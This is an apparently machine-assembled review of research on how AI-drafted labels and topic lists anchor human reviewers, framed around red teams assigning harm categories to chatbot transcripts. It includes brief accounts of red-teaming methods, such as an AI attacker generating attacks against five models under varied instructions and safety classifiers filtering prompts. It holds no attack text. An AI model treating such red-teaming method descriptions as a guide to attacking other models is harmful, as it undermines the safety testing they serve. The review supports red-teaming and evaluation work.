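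Training may also affect whether reviewers accept wrong suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more errors than people who worked without AI. This increase was larger for Prolific workers than for tutors in three of the four kinds of AI assistance, including the one that showed only a label. Without AI, the two groups did about equally well on the same questions, so the tutors' advantage seems to come from resisting bad suggestions, not simply from knowing more of the answers.

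But expertise does not reliably protect reviewers from anchoring, because the experts in the policy-interview and school-plan studies shifted substantially towards the model's topics. Practice with the particular list of labels may help more than knowledge of the subject. None of these studies separates the two effects. Doing so would be useful because a red team can train its reviewers on a list much faster than it can turn them into experts on medicine or extremism.

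The quality of the drafts matters too. Belcavello and colleagues had five trained annotators label semantic frames in Brazilian television news, first by hand and then, on different sentences, by correcting drafts from a parser built on a language model. The annotators accepted only 7% of the drafts unchanged, deleted 20%, and edited most of the rest. Their range of frames also widened, from an average of 68 different frames per document in the manual round to 81 with drafts, whereas Francis and colleagues describe a narrowing.

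These drafts were visibly unfinished, with only 34% of the minimum set of elements that the guidelines require, against 96% for people working alone, so the annotators had to work on nearly every one. Drafts that obviously need repair may keep reviewers more alert than fluent, complete ones. Even so, the corrected annotations were more similar to the parser's drafts than the manual ones were, at 0.78 against 0.63 on a scale where 1 means identical. Here too, the manual round always came first, and the annotators were co-authors of the paper, who may have been unusually conscientious.

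### Newer models

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. The 2026 studies offer only partial evidence on whether reviewers treat drafts from newer models differently. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that experts adopted 60% of the details a model had extracted from texts, and that extraction took 25% less time. The adoption rate alone doesn't show how much the model's output anchored the experts. *AnnoABSA* (2026) describes a tool in which Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, suggests which features of a product or service a review praises or criticises. Annotation was significantly faster in a small test, but this doesn't show whether the suggestions anchored the annotators.

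Better suggestions would help most where the correct label is clear, because reviewers who copy them would copy fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes might be harder to spot if they look plausible. Where the label is disputable, a stronger model may not reduce anchoring at all, since its suggestion would still be only one of several defensible answers.

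## Does the effect appear in judgements about harmful content?

It does, at least when a model suggests one specific, plausible category. In the most relevant experiment, fewer than half of the participants chose the right legal category for an illegal post after an AI suggested a wrong one. But in an experiment on conversations much like red-team transcripts, a simple label of "toxic" or "not toxic" had no measurable effect.

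### Why people disagree about harm

Harm labels depend on definitions that vary. Researchers at Caltech give the example of "you are awful at this", which might be toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but might not count as hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group. A reviewer who sees the draft label "toxic" can't be sure whether the model used the definition in its prompt or one it learned in training.

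People also disagree when they all use the same scale. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ratings varied most for prompts of middling to high harm, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% once the researchers allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, so raters would probably disagree less about a typical batch of red-team transcripts.

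Annotators can disagree substantially on ordinary safety data. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people judged intent in 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They failed to agree unanimously in 30% of conversations when the category was non-violent crime, but in only 4% when it was harassment. Three language models given the same definitions failed to agree in 8% and 4%, respectively. The models were more consistent on non-violent crime, but that doesn't mean they were more accurate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, and argues that people would probably conflict more often.

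*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Raters generally agreed well on how harmful a model's outputs were, and those who differed were usually only one step apart. But they were rating severity, and two reviewers could agree exactly on how bad a transcript is while one labels it "medical advice" and the other "manipulation".

When reviewers would have disagreed without a draft label, the label may hide a disagreement that the developers would want to know about, rather than cause a mistake.

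Judgements about harmful content usually have no answer key, so teams substitute a majority vote or a model's own labels. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, uses a model's labels. Ten people checked the label on each sampled item. They saw the item, its risk category and the relevant rule, and decided whether the item broke the rule. Individual checkers matched the model's label 81.6% of the time, but only 72.6% for chatbot responses written to fall near a policy boundary. Because the checkers were given the category, these figures don't show whether they would have chosen the same one.

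### Reporting illegal posts with an AI's help

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) based its test on German court cases, which provided an answer key. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content and explain their reasons. The researchers built a mock social network with a reporting form modelled on Facebook's German one, which offers more than 20 legal provisions to choose from.

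The analysis covered 450 crowdworkers recruited in Germany, with 150 in each of three groups. Each participant saw a feed of 12 posts. Ten were harmless, and the other two were versions of the same illegal case, such as incitement to hatred or a display of banned symbols.

One group filled in the form without help. The single-suggestion group saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The arguments group saw points for and against various provisions, with none highlighted. In both assisted groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the single-suggestion group saw the wrong provision highlighted, and the arguments group saw stronger arguments for that provision than for the others.

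The table shows how many participants chose the right provision.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, the arguments group was 28 points more accurate than the single-suggestion group, and its remaining mistakes tended to be legally closer to the right answer. When the AI was right, the single-suggestion group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results don't rule out that arguments reduced accuracy by five points or more in that case. Decisions with arguments also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds against 204.

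The arguments group may have succeeded partly because of how the researchers wrote the arguments. Many of the less relevant provisions had only thin or placeholder text, which could have helped participants narrow a long list to a few serious candidates. A real system might not give that clue.

### How far did the suggestion pull people?

Sekwenz and colleagues compare the unaided group with the others only on the quality of written explanations, and don't report how often it chose the right provision. The 28-point gap therefore shows that people did better with one kind of assistance than with the other when the AI was wrong, but not how much worse they did with a wrong suggestion than they would have done alone.

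The contrast between right and wrong suggestions gives some idea. The same people judged two versions of the same case, and their accuracy fell from 86.7% to 46.0% when the suggestion was wrong. In the copying model, with copying rate *a* and unaided accuracy *h*, a reviewer is right with probability a + (1 − a)·h if the draft is right, and (1 − a)·h if it is wrong. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves *a*:

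a = 0.867 − 0.460 ≈ 0.41

So participants behaved as if they had copied about two in five suggestions, which is close to the estimates from the school-plan and policy-interview studies. The same subtraction gives only 0.08 for the arguments group.

The model also gives an estimate of unaided accuracy. Dividing 0.46 by 0.59 gives 78% for the single-suggestion group, and dividing 0.74 by 0.92 gives 80% for the arguments group. If the true figure is about 78%, a right suggestion improved accuracy by roughly 9 points and a wrong one reduced it by roughly 32. The two estimates are close, but they can't replace the missing measurement, because they assume that people copy every kind of suggestion equally often, and the results for different kinds of error show that they don't.

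### Near misses do the most damage

The researchers planted three kinds of error. For a post inciting hatred, a near miss was a closely related provision, such as incitement to crime. An overbroad error was a looser provision, such as insult. An out-of-scope error was an irrelevant provision, such as data forgery.

Near misses reduced accuracy the most. With a single suggestion, about 23% of participants were right after a near miss, 44% after an overbroad error and 75% after an out-of-scope one. With arguments, between 70% and 80% were right after each type of error. These percentages are estimates based on the odds ratios that Sekwenz and colleagues report and the overall totals.

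These percentages are rough because the odds ratios have wide margins of error and adjust for differences between cases. By this estimate, the arguments gave little or no advantage for out-of-scope errors, which most people in the single-suggestion group noticed anyway. Sekwenz and colleagues, however, describe the arguments as an advantage for every kind of error.

In the invented red-teaming example, the suggested label "medical advice" is close but wrong for the nine transcripts with the manipulative "patient". To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask whether another label would fit better, and she has little reason to ask when the suggested one already seems to fit.

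Her task is also harder than the one in the experiment, where the right provision was always available to the participants. Her list has no entry for this kind of manipulation, so she would have to reject a label that seems to fit without having a better one to replace it.

Li and colleagues found that crime, self-harm and harm to children raised harm ratings, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones. This may make the problem worse. If reviewers weigh harms similarly when they choose labels, they will give more attention to a danger to the patient's health than to his growing distrust of his family. Nobody has tested this, and rating severity is not the same task as choosing a category.

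Near misses are probably also common in practice. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that AI detectors scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of these were offensive but not hate speech, because they used profane or aggressive language without targeting a protected group. The experiment used the three kinds of error in roughly equal numbers, so if a real model makes mostly near misses, its wrong suggestions could mislead reviewers more often than the overall figure of 46% correct implies.

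Overbroad errors matter more for cluster names. "Conversations about health" would cover all 40 transcripts in the medical cluster and still hide the nine. Reviewers may be even less inclined to reject a broad cluster name than an overbroad provision in the experiment, because the provision was wrong, while the name can be true but unhelpful.

### Explanations and the out-of-scope option

Participants also had to justify their reports, and two trained coders scored the justifications. The scores didn't differ significantly between the three groups or fall significantly when the AI was wrong. The form prompted everyone for legal elements and evidence, which may have evened out the quality. Still, a red team that asks reviewers to justify their labels shouldn't expect labels copied from the AI to have weaker justifications.

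After out-of-scope errors, Sekwenz and colleagues counted 100% of the arguments group and 95.5% of the single-suggestion group as having "misrouted" the post because they didn't choose the out-of-scope option. But only the AI's suggestion was out of scope, so the count included anyone who ignored it and picked the correct provision. The researchers attribute the result to a limitation of the measurement or the interface. It is not evidence that reviewers would fail to use "Other" for a harm missing from their list.

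### Experiments that found no effect

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) used material much closer to red-team transcripts, taking conversations from DICES, a dataset in which people try to provoke a chatbot and many annotators rate the results. The researchers asked 232 crowdworkers in the United States whether the chatbot's last response in each of 28 conversations was toxic. Each person judged seven conversations in each of four conditions, in random order. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of the DICES annotators.

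Participants were right 49.8% of the time without AI help and 48.2% of the time when they saw an AI's verdict of "toxic" or "not toxic", which is not a meaningful difference. If they had often copied the verdict, their accuracy should have risen, because the AI was probably right in nearly nine out of ten conversations. Even if their true accuracy with the AI's help were 52.3%, the upper end of the margin of error, they would have copied the verdict only about 7% of the time. This estimate assumes that the AI was as accurate on these conversations as on the rest of the dataset.

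However, participants in every condition also saw a label from one group of human annotators, Asian millennial women with a college degree. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a second label, not the effect of showing a label to someone who has seen none. Participants also did no better than chance, which is odd because the human label they saw matched the majority in about 85% of the dataset. Either they gave little weight to any label, or these conversations were unusually difficult.

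People did change their answers when the AI instead named a pattern in the response, such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative", and added a short excerpt and a sentence of explanation. Accuracy rose to 60.9%, although some people benefited much more than others. A draft harm label is more like these hints than a bare verdict, because it also names something specific for the reviewer to look for. The hints came from a model trained to point out what the human label had missed, and more general hints from another system didn't help. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether a misleading hint with an equally well-chosen excerpt would shift people's answers just as far in the wrong direction.

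*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also looked for anchoring and concluded that it was negligible. Annotators sorted image-text pairs into five kinds of hate speech or "not hateful", after seeing a model's judgement and explanation for the image alone and for the text alone. The same annotators then labelled 500 new pairs without these hints. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.59 with the hints and 0.57 without.

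This is weak evidence against anchoring, because the model never suggested a label for the combined pair and the annotators had practised with its hints before they worked without them. Stable agreement also doesn't rule out copying. With the values of *p* and *q* from the earlier worked example, a copying rate of 0.3 would leave agreement between reviewers at 59%, compared with 60% without drafts. Copying makes reviewers agree when both do it but can make them disagree when only one does, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

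Sun and colleagues also note that agreement reached 0.94 with and without hints after filtering, but the filtering removed items on which annotators disagreed, so agreement was bound to be high. In the main dataset, it also removed 276 items on which the annotators' consensus differed from the intended label. Since models had written many of the captions to fit an intended label, this step could discard cases in which annotators had jointly overruled a model.

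### Red-team transcripts

A literature search found no experiment in which reviewers assigned harm categories to red-team transcripts both with and without a model's drafts. Guo and colleagues used similar conversations but asked only whether a response was toxic. Sekwenz and colleagues used short social media posts, but their participants had to choose from a long list of overlapping categories, as a red-team reviewer does. The Sekwenz result is probably the better guide to the effect of draft harm labels, because a reviewer can make a near-miss error only when there are neighbouring categories to confuse.

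## Do reviewers miss the categories that the model missed?

Reviewers probably do miss the categories that the model missed, but the most direct evidence comes from only ten people. Choi et al. and Akter et al. each had some analysts list the topics in a set of documents unassisted, while others worked with a model's list. The analysts who saw a model's list finished with fewer topics, and they seem to have found few of the topics that the model had missed.

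Earlier sections used the second stage of each study, in which analysts assigned topics from a finished list. The first stage is more relevant here because the analysts had to decide which topics belonged on the list, as a reviewer does when she approves cluster names.

### Starting from a blank page or from the model's list

Choi and colleagues asked four policy experts to analyse four transcripts of interviews with people who shape AI policy in India, each about an hour long. Two experts had only the transcripts. The other two also had GPT-4's list of 22 topics, with definitions, and its labels for each paragraph. Each expert read two of the transcripts alone and then agreed on a list with a partner.

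The unassisted experts found 14 and 21 topics, with eight in common, and kept all 27 distinct topics. The assisted experts found 14 and 12, with six in common, and cut the combined 20 to 12. Just over half of the gap between 27 and 12 therefore arose when the pairs merged their lists rather than when they read the transcripts. The assisted experts mostly edited by grouping or deleting the model's topics, and they added few of their own.

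In the study by Akter and colleagues, six analysts read the same 11 school improvement plans, in which principals set out their goals for the year. Two analysts worked unassisted, two saw eight topics from GPT-4o-mini, and two saw the same topics with a warning about anchoring. Each analyst worked alone, and then each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a list. In both studies, everyone then met to draw up a final list.

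| Number of topics | Policy interviews | School plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model's list | 22 | 8 |
| Unassisted pair | 27 | 15 |
| Pair who saw the model's list | 12 | 8 |
| Pair who saw the list and a warning | – | 11 |
| Final list | 20 | 13 |
| Final topics absent from the model's list | 5 | 5 |

Haste doesn't obviously explain the shorter lists. In the school-plan study, the assisted pair who saw no warning and the unassisted pair both spent a little over six minutes on each plan.

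### Who found the missing topics?

The five topics missing from the model's list of policy topics were civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Choi and colleagues don't print the two pairs' lists separately, but a caption describes the five as topics the unassisted pair considered important. The assisted pair may also have found one or two of them, but probably not most, since their topics mostly matched the model's.

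For the school plans, the five missing topics were classroom management, classroom culture, attendance, graduation, and college and career readiness. Akter and colleagues don't say which pair listed which topics, but they compare the lists and report their lengths. Matching the compared entries to those lengths suggests that only the unassisted pair listed attendance, graduation, and college and career readiness. The warned pair apparently listed classroom management and classroom culture, and the pair who saw the model's list without a warning apparently listed none of the five. This is a reconstruction, so some topics could be assigned to the wrong pair.

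Only some of the missing topics were subtle or specific to the context, although both teams of researchers describe them that way. When unassisted analysts later labelled a different set of plans, they assigned attendance, one of the missing topics, to about 31% of the text fields, more often than any other topic except academic goals. In the first set of policy interviews, civil society advocacy had a coverage of 16.4%, whereas transportation had 1.8%. A red team therefore shouldn't assume that a harm is rare because it is missing from the model's list.

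### How much can ten people show?

With two people in each group, one unusual person can decide the result. One unassisted policy expert and one assisted expert each found 14 topics, so much of the difference before merging came from the other unassisted expert, who found 21. If seeing a model's list made no difference, the unassisted pair would still have the longest human list in both studies about one time in six (1/2 × 1/3).

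The policy experts also knew which pair had the model's help, so the unassisted pair may have tried harder to produce detailed topics. But the unassisted experts had seen a little of the model's work, because Choi and colleagues gave everyone two example topics, on start-ups and data governance, that appear on the model's list with the same definitions. This probably made the pairs' lists more alike.

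Deciding that a topic is "missing" also takes judgement. The model's list had no "Civil Society Advocacy" or "Policy Institutions", but a lenient judge might have counted both as partly covered, because the list's definition of public–private partnerships mentions civil society and the list includes "Technology Governance". Policing and surveillance is a clearer omission, because nothing on the list comes close to it.

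The final list is an imperfect standard for judging what the model missed because the unassisted pair helped write it. If all four experts had started from the model's list, perhaps nobody would have proposed policing and surveillance, and the model would have appeared to miss fewer categories.

Both models are old, and a current model might well have listed attendance, leaving fewer missing categories for people to add. We still wouldn't know whether people add the categories that a better list lacks, and those may be harder to notice.

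### People miss categories too

An unassisted reviewer can't be relied on to find everything. *The AI Co-Ethnographer* (2025) compared codebooks from two people and a model, using evaluators' judgements of how closely the codes were related. The average relatedness score was 0.58 between the two people's codebooks, and 0.64 and 0.55 between the model's codebook and each of theirs. By this measure, the model differed from each person about as much as the two people differed from each other.

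This makes the model a reasonable additional analyst. But two people who work separately will usually miss somewhat different categories, so each can catch some of what the other missed. If both start from the model's list, they may both miss the categories it left out.

Some researchers do add categories to a model's draft. *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) followed three researchers who coded with an AI tool. They deleted and replaced codes and added new categories. One rejected the AI's "Professional (dis)engagement" because he thought it misrepresented a participant who remained committed to work. This is evidence that people do more than trim a model's suggestions. But three people are too few to outweigh the other results, and they may still have missed some categories.

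Returning to the source text may help reviewers notice categories the model missed. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026), a model proposed codes, and a researcher then went through the text line by line, removing bad codes and adding omitted ones. This is more demanding than checking whether a list looks complete. But the assisted policy experts had also read their transcripts, yet added few topics of their own.

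### Are fewer, broader topics worse?

A shorter list can be better. The four policy experts eventually agreed on 20 topics, so they evidently didn't want all 27 from the unassisted pair. The unassisted school analysts listed state and local assessments as separate topics, but the whole group settled on a single topic for academic assessments.

A broad heading is a problem when it covers things that need different treatment. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) shows how much detail a list with reasonable headings can leave out. A trained researcher produced 7 broad codes containing 65 detailed ones, while language models produced 10 broad codes containing 22 detailed ones. Someone who compared only the broad codes might have thought the models' list was fuller, but everything on it except ethical considerations had a counterpart on the researcher's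 list.

*Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) also reports that a model grouped more codes into broader themes than a human analyst did. Both studies compare lists that people and models made separately, so they show what a reviewer might need to add to a model's list, but not whether she would add it.

In the invented red-teaming example, requests for medical advice and manipulation of a patient need different tests and probably different fixes, so a shorter list that puts both under "Health" would be worse.

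The topics in the policy study were broad partly because Choi and colleagues told the model to make them "as generalizable as possible" and broad enough for later subtopics. A red team can ask for narrower category names, which should reduce this problem but won't help with a harm that the model doesn't distinguish from other harms.

### What discussion with unassisted colleagues restored

When the pairs met, all five missing policy topics returned and reached the final list. Observers noted that experts "adamantly defended" the topic of policing and surveillance, although it took up little of the transcripts. The final list for the school plans also included all five topics that the model had missed. The group discarded two of the model's topics, "Education" and "School Improvement Planning", as too broad.

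So people who had worked from the model's list could recognise a missing topic once a colleague proposed it, but they struggled to think of it themselves. This is encouraging for red teams, because one reviewer who hasn't seen the model's list may be able to fill gaps for several who have.

Akter and colleagues suggest that discussion helped to add what the model had missed. I think the presence of colleagues who hadn't seen the list probably mattered more than the discussion itself. The assisted pair in the school-plan study also had a 30-minute discussion, and apparently they still had none of the five missing topics afterwards. The assisted policy experts ended their discussion with a shorter list. *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (2025) reports a related concern from an earlier study of CoAIcoder, a tool whose AI suggestions increased agreement but risked making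 it "shallow", because researchers converged on the suggestions without interpreting the material deeply themselves.

Discussion didn't remove the model's influence either. The final list of policy topics uses the model's definitions of digital governance and marginalised populations word for word. The experts renamed its "Gender Studies" to "Gender Issues" but kept part of its definition. This may be harmless, since the definitions are sensible, but it means the final list is not what four unassisted experts would have written.

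### Warning people about anchoring

The warning in the school-plan study explained anchoring, told analysts that the model's suggestions might make the final list less diverse, and asked them to be "extra critical". The warned pair listed three more topics than the other assisted pair and seem to have found two of the five missing ones. But they kept seven of the model's eight topics, so they must have kept at least one of the two that the whole group later discarded as too broad.

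Akter and colleagues counted only three topics shared between the model and the assisted pair who received no warning. A warning is unlikely to make people keep more of the model's topics, so the difference probably reflects the individuals or how the researchers matched names. For example, "School Assessment and Achievement" on one of the assisted lists differs by one word from the model's "Student Assessment and Achievement".

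The second stage is a larger test in which each analyst worked under all three conditions. When suggestions were on screen, average agreement with the model was 73.44% without the warning and 71.41% with it, both far above the unassisted level. In the copying model, the warning lowered the copying rate from about 0.41 to 0.37. Agreement between analysts barely changed, with a kappa of 0.71 without the warning and 0.69 with it.

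This test of warnings was imperfect. The analysts worked first without suggestions, then with them, and finally with the warning, so fatigue could have hidden some of the warning's benefit. Any analyst from the warned pair had also read the warning in the first stage, before working in the condition meant to be unwarned. Still, the results give a red team no reason to rely on a warning alone.

The warning's wording may also have limited its effect on missing topics. It included instructions to decide whether the model's annotations were correct and to delete or modify them as analysts saw fit, but no instruction to look for topics the model had left out. An instruction to name one harm missing from the draft list might work better, but neither study tried it.

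### After the missing topics joined the list

In the second stage of each study, everyone used the final list, so the model could assign the missing topics too. However, Akter and colleagues' estimates imply that it never assigned classroom management, graduation or instruction to any of the 36 text fields. Unassisted analysts assigned classroom management in about two of their 60 judgements, while analysts who saw the model's suggestions without a warning assigned it in almost none of theirs.

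A difference of two cases to none could easily be due to chance. But a red team that adds a new harm to its list should check whether the model uses the new label. If it doesn't, the team may conclude that the harm is absent when the reviewers have just not seen any drafts that mention it.

Akter and colleagues found no significant difference between conditions in how often analysts assigned any of the 13 topics, and concluded that topic identification was stable. The data support this conclusion only weakly. For the most common topics, the standard errors were around seven or eight percentage points, so the study would usually have missed a true difference of ten points. Analysts could also have used a topic equally often in every condition but assigned it to different passages, which would explain how agreement with the model could rise while the totals stayed about the same.

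The second stage also shows the gain in speed that teams hope for when they accept these risks. In the policy study, the experts' average speed rose from 96.4 to 225.0 words a minute when they saw the model's suggestions. These figures leave out one expert who was interrupted and who worked faster without suggestions. Including that expert reduces the gain from 134% to about 64%. In the school-plan study, analysts were no faster with suggestions and no warning, at 71 words a minute, than without suggestions, at 74. They reached 90 words a minute with suggestions and a warning, but they did that condition last, so practice may explain the increase.

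### Red teams that inherit their categories

Two studies of red teaming bear on the problem, although neither compares reviewers with and without a model's list of harms.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, ten of whom reused existing datasets. These practitioners rarely challenged the definitions of harm they had inherited. One practitioner considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy, but this reasoning holds only if the taxonomy is complete.

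One practitioner removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their inherited labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation. He could compare those labels with the prompts, but someone working with a list of harm categories that lacks emotional manipulation has no such label to object to.

Some practitioners also used models to select the material they would see. One used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts and kept only those that drew a harmful response according to Llama Guard, another automated safety classifier. If either tool misses a harm, the prompt is removed before anyone can review it. Careful reviewers can correct wrong labels on the remaining prompts but can't recover the missing ones.

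The practitioners' backgrounds may have made gaps in their inherited lists harder to notice. All 22 had trained in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields on red teaming. A psychiatrist might have recognised the manipulation of a patient more readily. But interviews can't show how many harms the practitioners missed, and the lists came from published datasets and taxonomies, which people may treat differently from a model's draft.

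### Harms that never reach the reviewer

A missing category can also affect red-teamers' attacks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then tested how instructions affect the results. They rewrote each of five real sets of instructions to target harm to autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that domain, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added one specific way of causing it.

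This produced 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five models. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Removing failed runs left 20,812 results.

The type of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the model under attack. On average, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. More detailed instructions reduced the success rate from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy harm and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail and then rose to 22.7%.

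Attacks also succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). This result is less certain because whether the instructions included a definition depended on which of the five original sets the researchers used, and those sets also differed in other ways.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't rule out harms that participants were never asked to look for. I agree, but the simulations support this only indirectly, because they measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many kinds of harm appeared. They also included no human red-teamers, who might stray further from their instructions than an AI attacker does and find harms nobody had named.

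As a result, an unlisted category may not appear in the transcripts at all. If the company in the invented example had asked its attackers to look only for dangerous medical advice, the nine transcripts about the manipulated patient might not exist. Without them, even a reviewer who ignored every draft label could not find the manipulation.

Feffer and colleagues considered the same problem in their own work. Three of them coded the instructions by hand and grouped the differences into 13 dimensions. They also asked an AI research tool to compare the instructions, and some of its output inspired an early draft of their table of dimensions. They revised every row and checked it against sources they had read themselves, but they acknowledge that the tool may have influenced which dimensions they noticed. Checking the rows this way would catch errors in them but would not necessarily reveal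 that a dimension was missing.

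## What do other fields show about items missing from a list?

People who work from an incomplete list usually give too little weight to what is missing, even when the list has a space for "other". Psychologists and survey researchers found this long before language models drafted topic lists. Radiology researchers found something similar when software failed to mark a cancer. These studies involved more people than the ten analysts in the policy-interview and school-plan studies, but none of them concerned harm categories, so comparing them with red teaming requires some care.

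### Reasons why a car won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into possible causes, and each cause into more specific ones. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks, such as a leak from buried nuclear waste, and someone has to decide which branches to draw. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment of theirs, published in 1978, that tested whether people notice missing branches.

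Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "All other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category would cause. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. Everyone read in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

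Students who allowed for the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "other". The researchers calculated the correct figure from the estimates of people who saw the full tree. They also tested professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
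| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and 39% under the branches that the first shortened tree left out. With the shortened tree, only about 6 of those 39 percentage points went to "other". The rest went to the branches that students could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

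The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", whereas students given the same tree moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues' description of the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people therefore seems a little harsh. However, there were only 29 mechanics across the two versions, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and they still left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

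In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. If the same happens with harms, a list with a missing category could make a chatbot seem safer overall, as well as distorting the picture of how it fails.

### Disputes about the fault-tree result

Later researchers confirmed that people underuse "other", but disagreed about the reason. One possible explanation is that participants reasonably assumed a fault tree drawn by an expert would include the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying the credibility of the tree's cover story, and attributed none of the underestimation to it.

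They attributed it instead to availability (people are less likely to think of causes the tree leaves out) and to ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A driver who turns the key and hears nothing might blame the battery when the starter motor is at fault. People then place a problem from a missing branch under a visible one, much as reviewers place a case of a manipulated patient under "medical advice". If credibility plays no part, telling reviewers that the model's list is unreliable may not help much. The weak effect of the warning in the school-plan study is consistent with this.

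*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes instead that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates therefore depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. The paper argues that availability and ambiguity can't fully account for this dependence.

But equal starting shares can't fully explain the car results either. A shortened tree has four categories, so "other" would start at 25%. People who adjusted upwards from there, even by too little, should have ended above 25%, but all three groups ended below it. Some participants presumably didn't think of the missing causes.

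Knowledge of the subject reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. In the 2005 studies, the bias shrank as people's knowledge grew, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that more knowledgeable people were more accurate but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

The same paper also reports that people who generated many reasons for a fault gave "other" a smaller share than people who generated only a few. The longer task felt more difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. In further experiments, this feeling influenced people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the reasons they had recalled. A red team that asks a novice reviewer for ten missing harms might therefore convince her that hardly any are missing.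 Asking for one or two may be safer, though nobody seems to have tested this with harm lists.

The comparison is limited mainly because these participants estimated from memory, with no broken cars to inspect, whereas a reviewer has transcripts. The fault-tree results probably apply best when she judges whether a finished list seems complete. They are less informative about what she would notice while reading.

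### Survey questions with and without a list

Survey researchers face a similar choice between open questions, which people answer in their own words, and closed questions, which offer a list of answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982) covered this choice in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, their review of how the form of a question affects the answers.

In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, Schuman and Scott (1987) tested how a list of options affects survey answers. They asked one group of Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They offered another group four problems, chosen because people rarely volunteered them: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. They also invited this second group to name a different problem if they preferred.

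Only 2.4% of the first group named any of the four answers on the list, but 60% of the second group chose one of them. The share answering "the quality of public schools" was about 1% in the first group and 32% in the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, roughly 59% of the people who would have given some other answer, or none, chose one from the list. That is higher than the copying rate of about 41% in several of the labelling experiments, even though the question explicitly allowed answers that weren't on the list.

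Sensible lists have a similar effect. After the 2008 presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them, either as an open question or with a list of five issues. According to its guide *Writing Survey Questions*, 43% of those who answered the open question named something that wasn't on the list, compared with 8% of those who heard the list. The economy, which was on the list, was the answer of 35% of people who got the open question and 58% of people who heard the list.

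Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answers open-ended questions, and that the few who don't answer seem uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer such questions in general. This is evidence against the concern that open questions are a poor baseline because they measure how articulate people are. It makes the volunteered answers more credible, though not necessarily complete.

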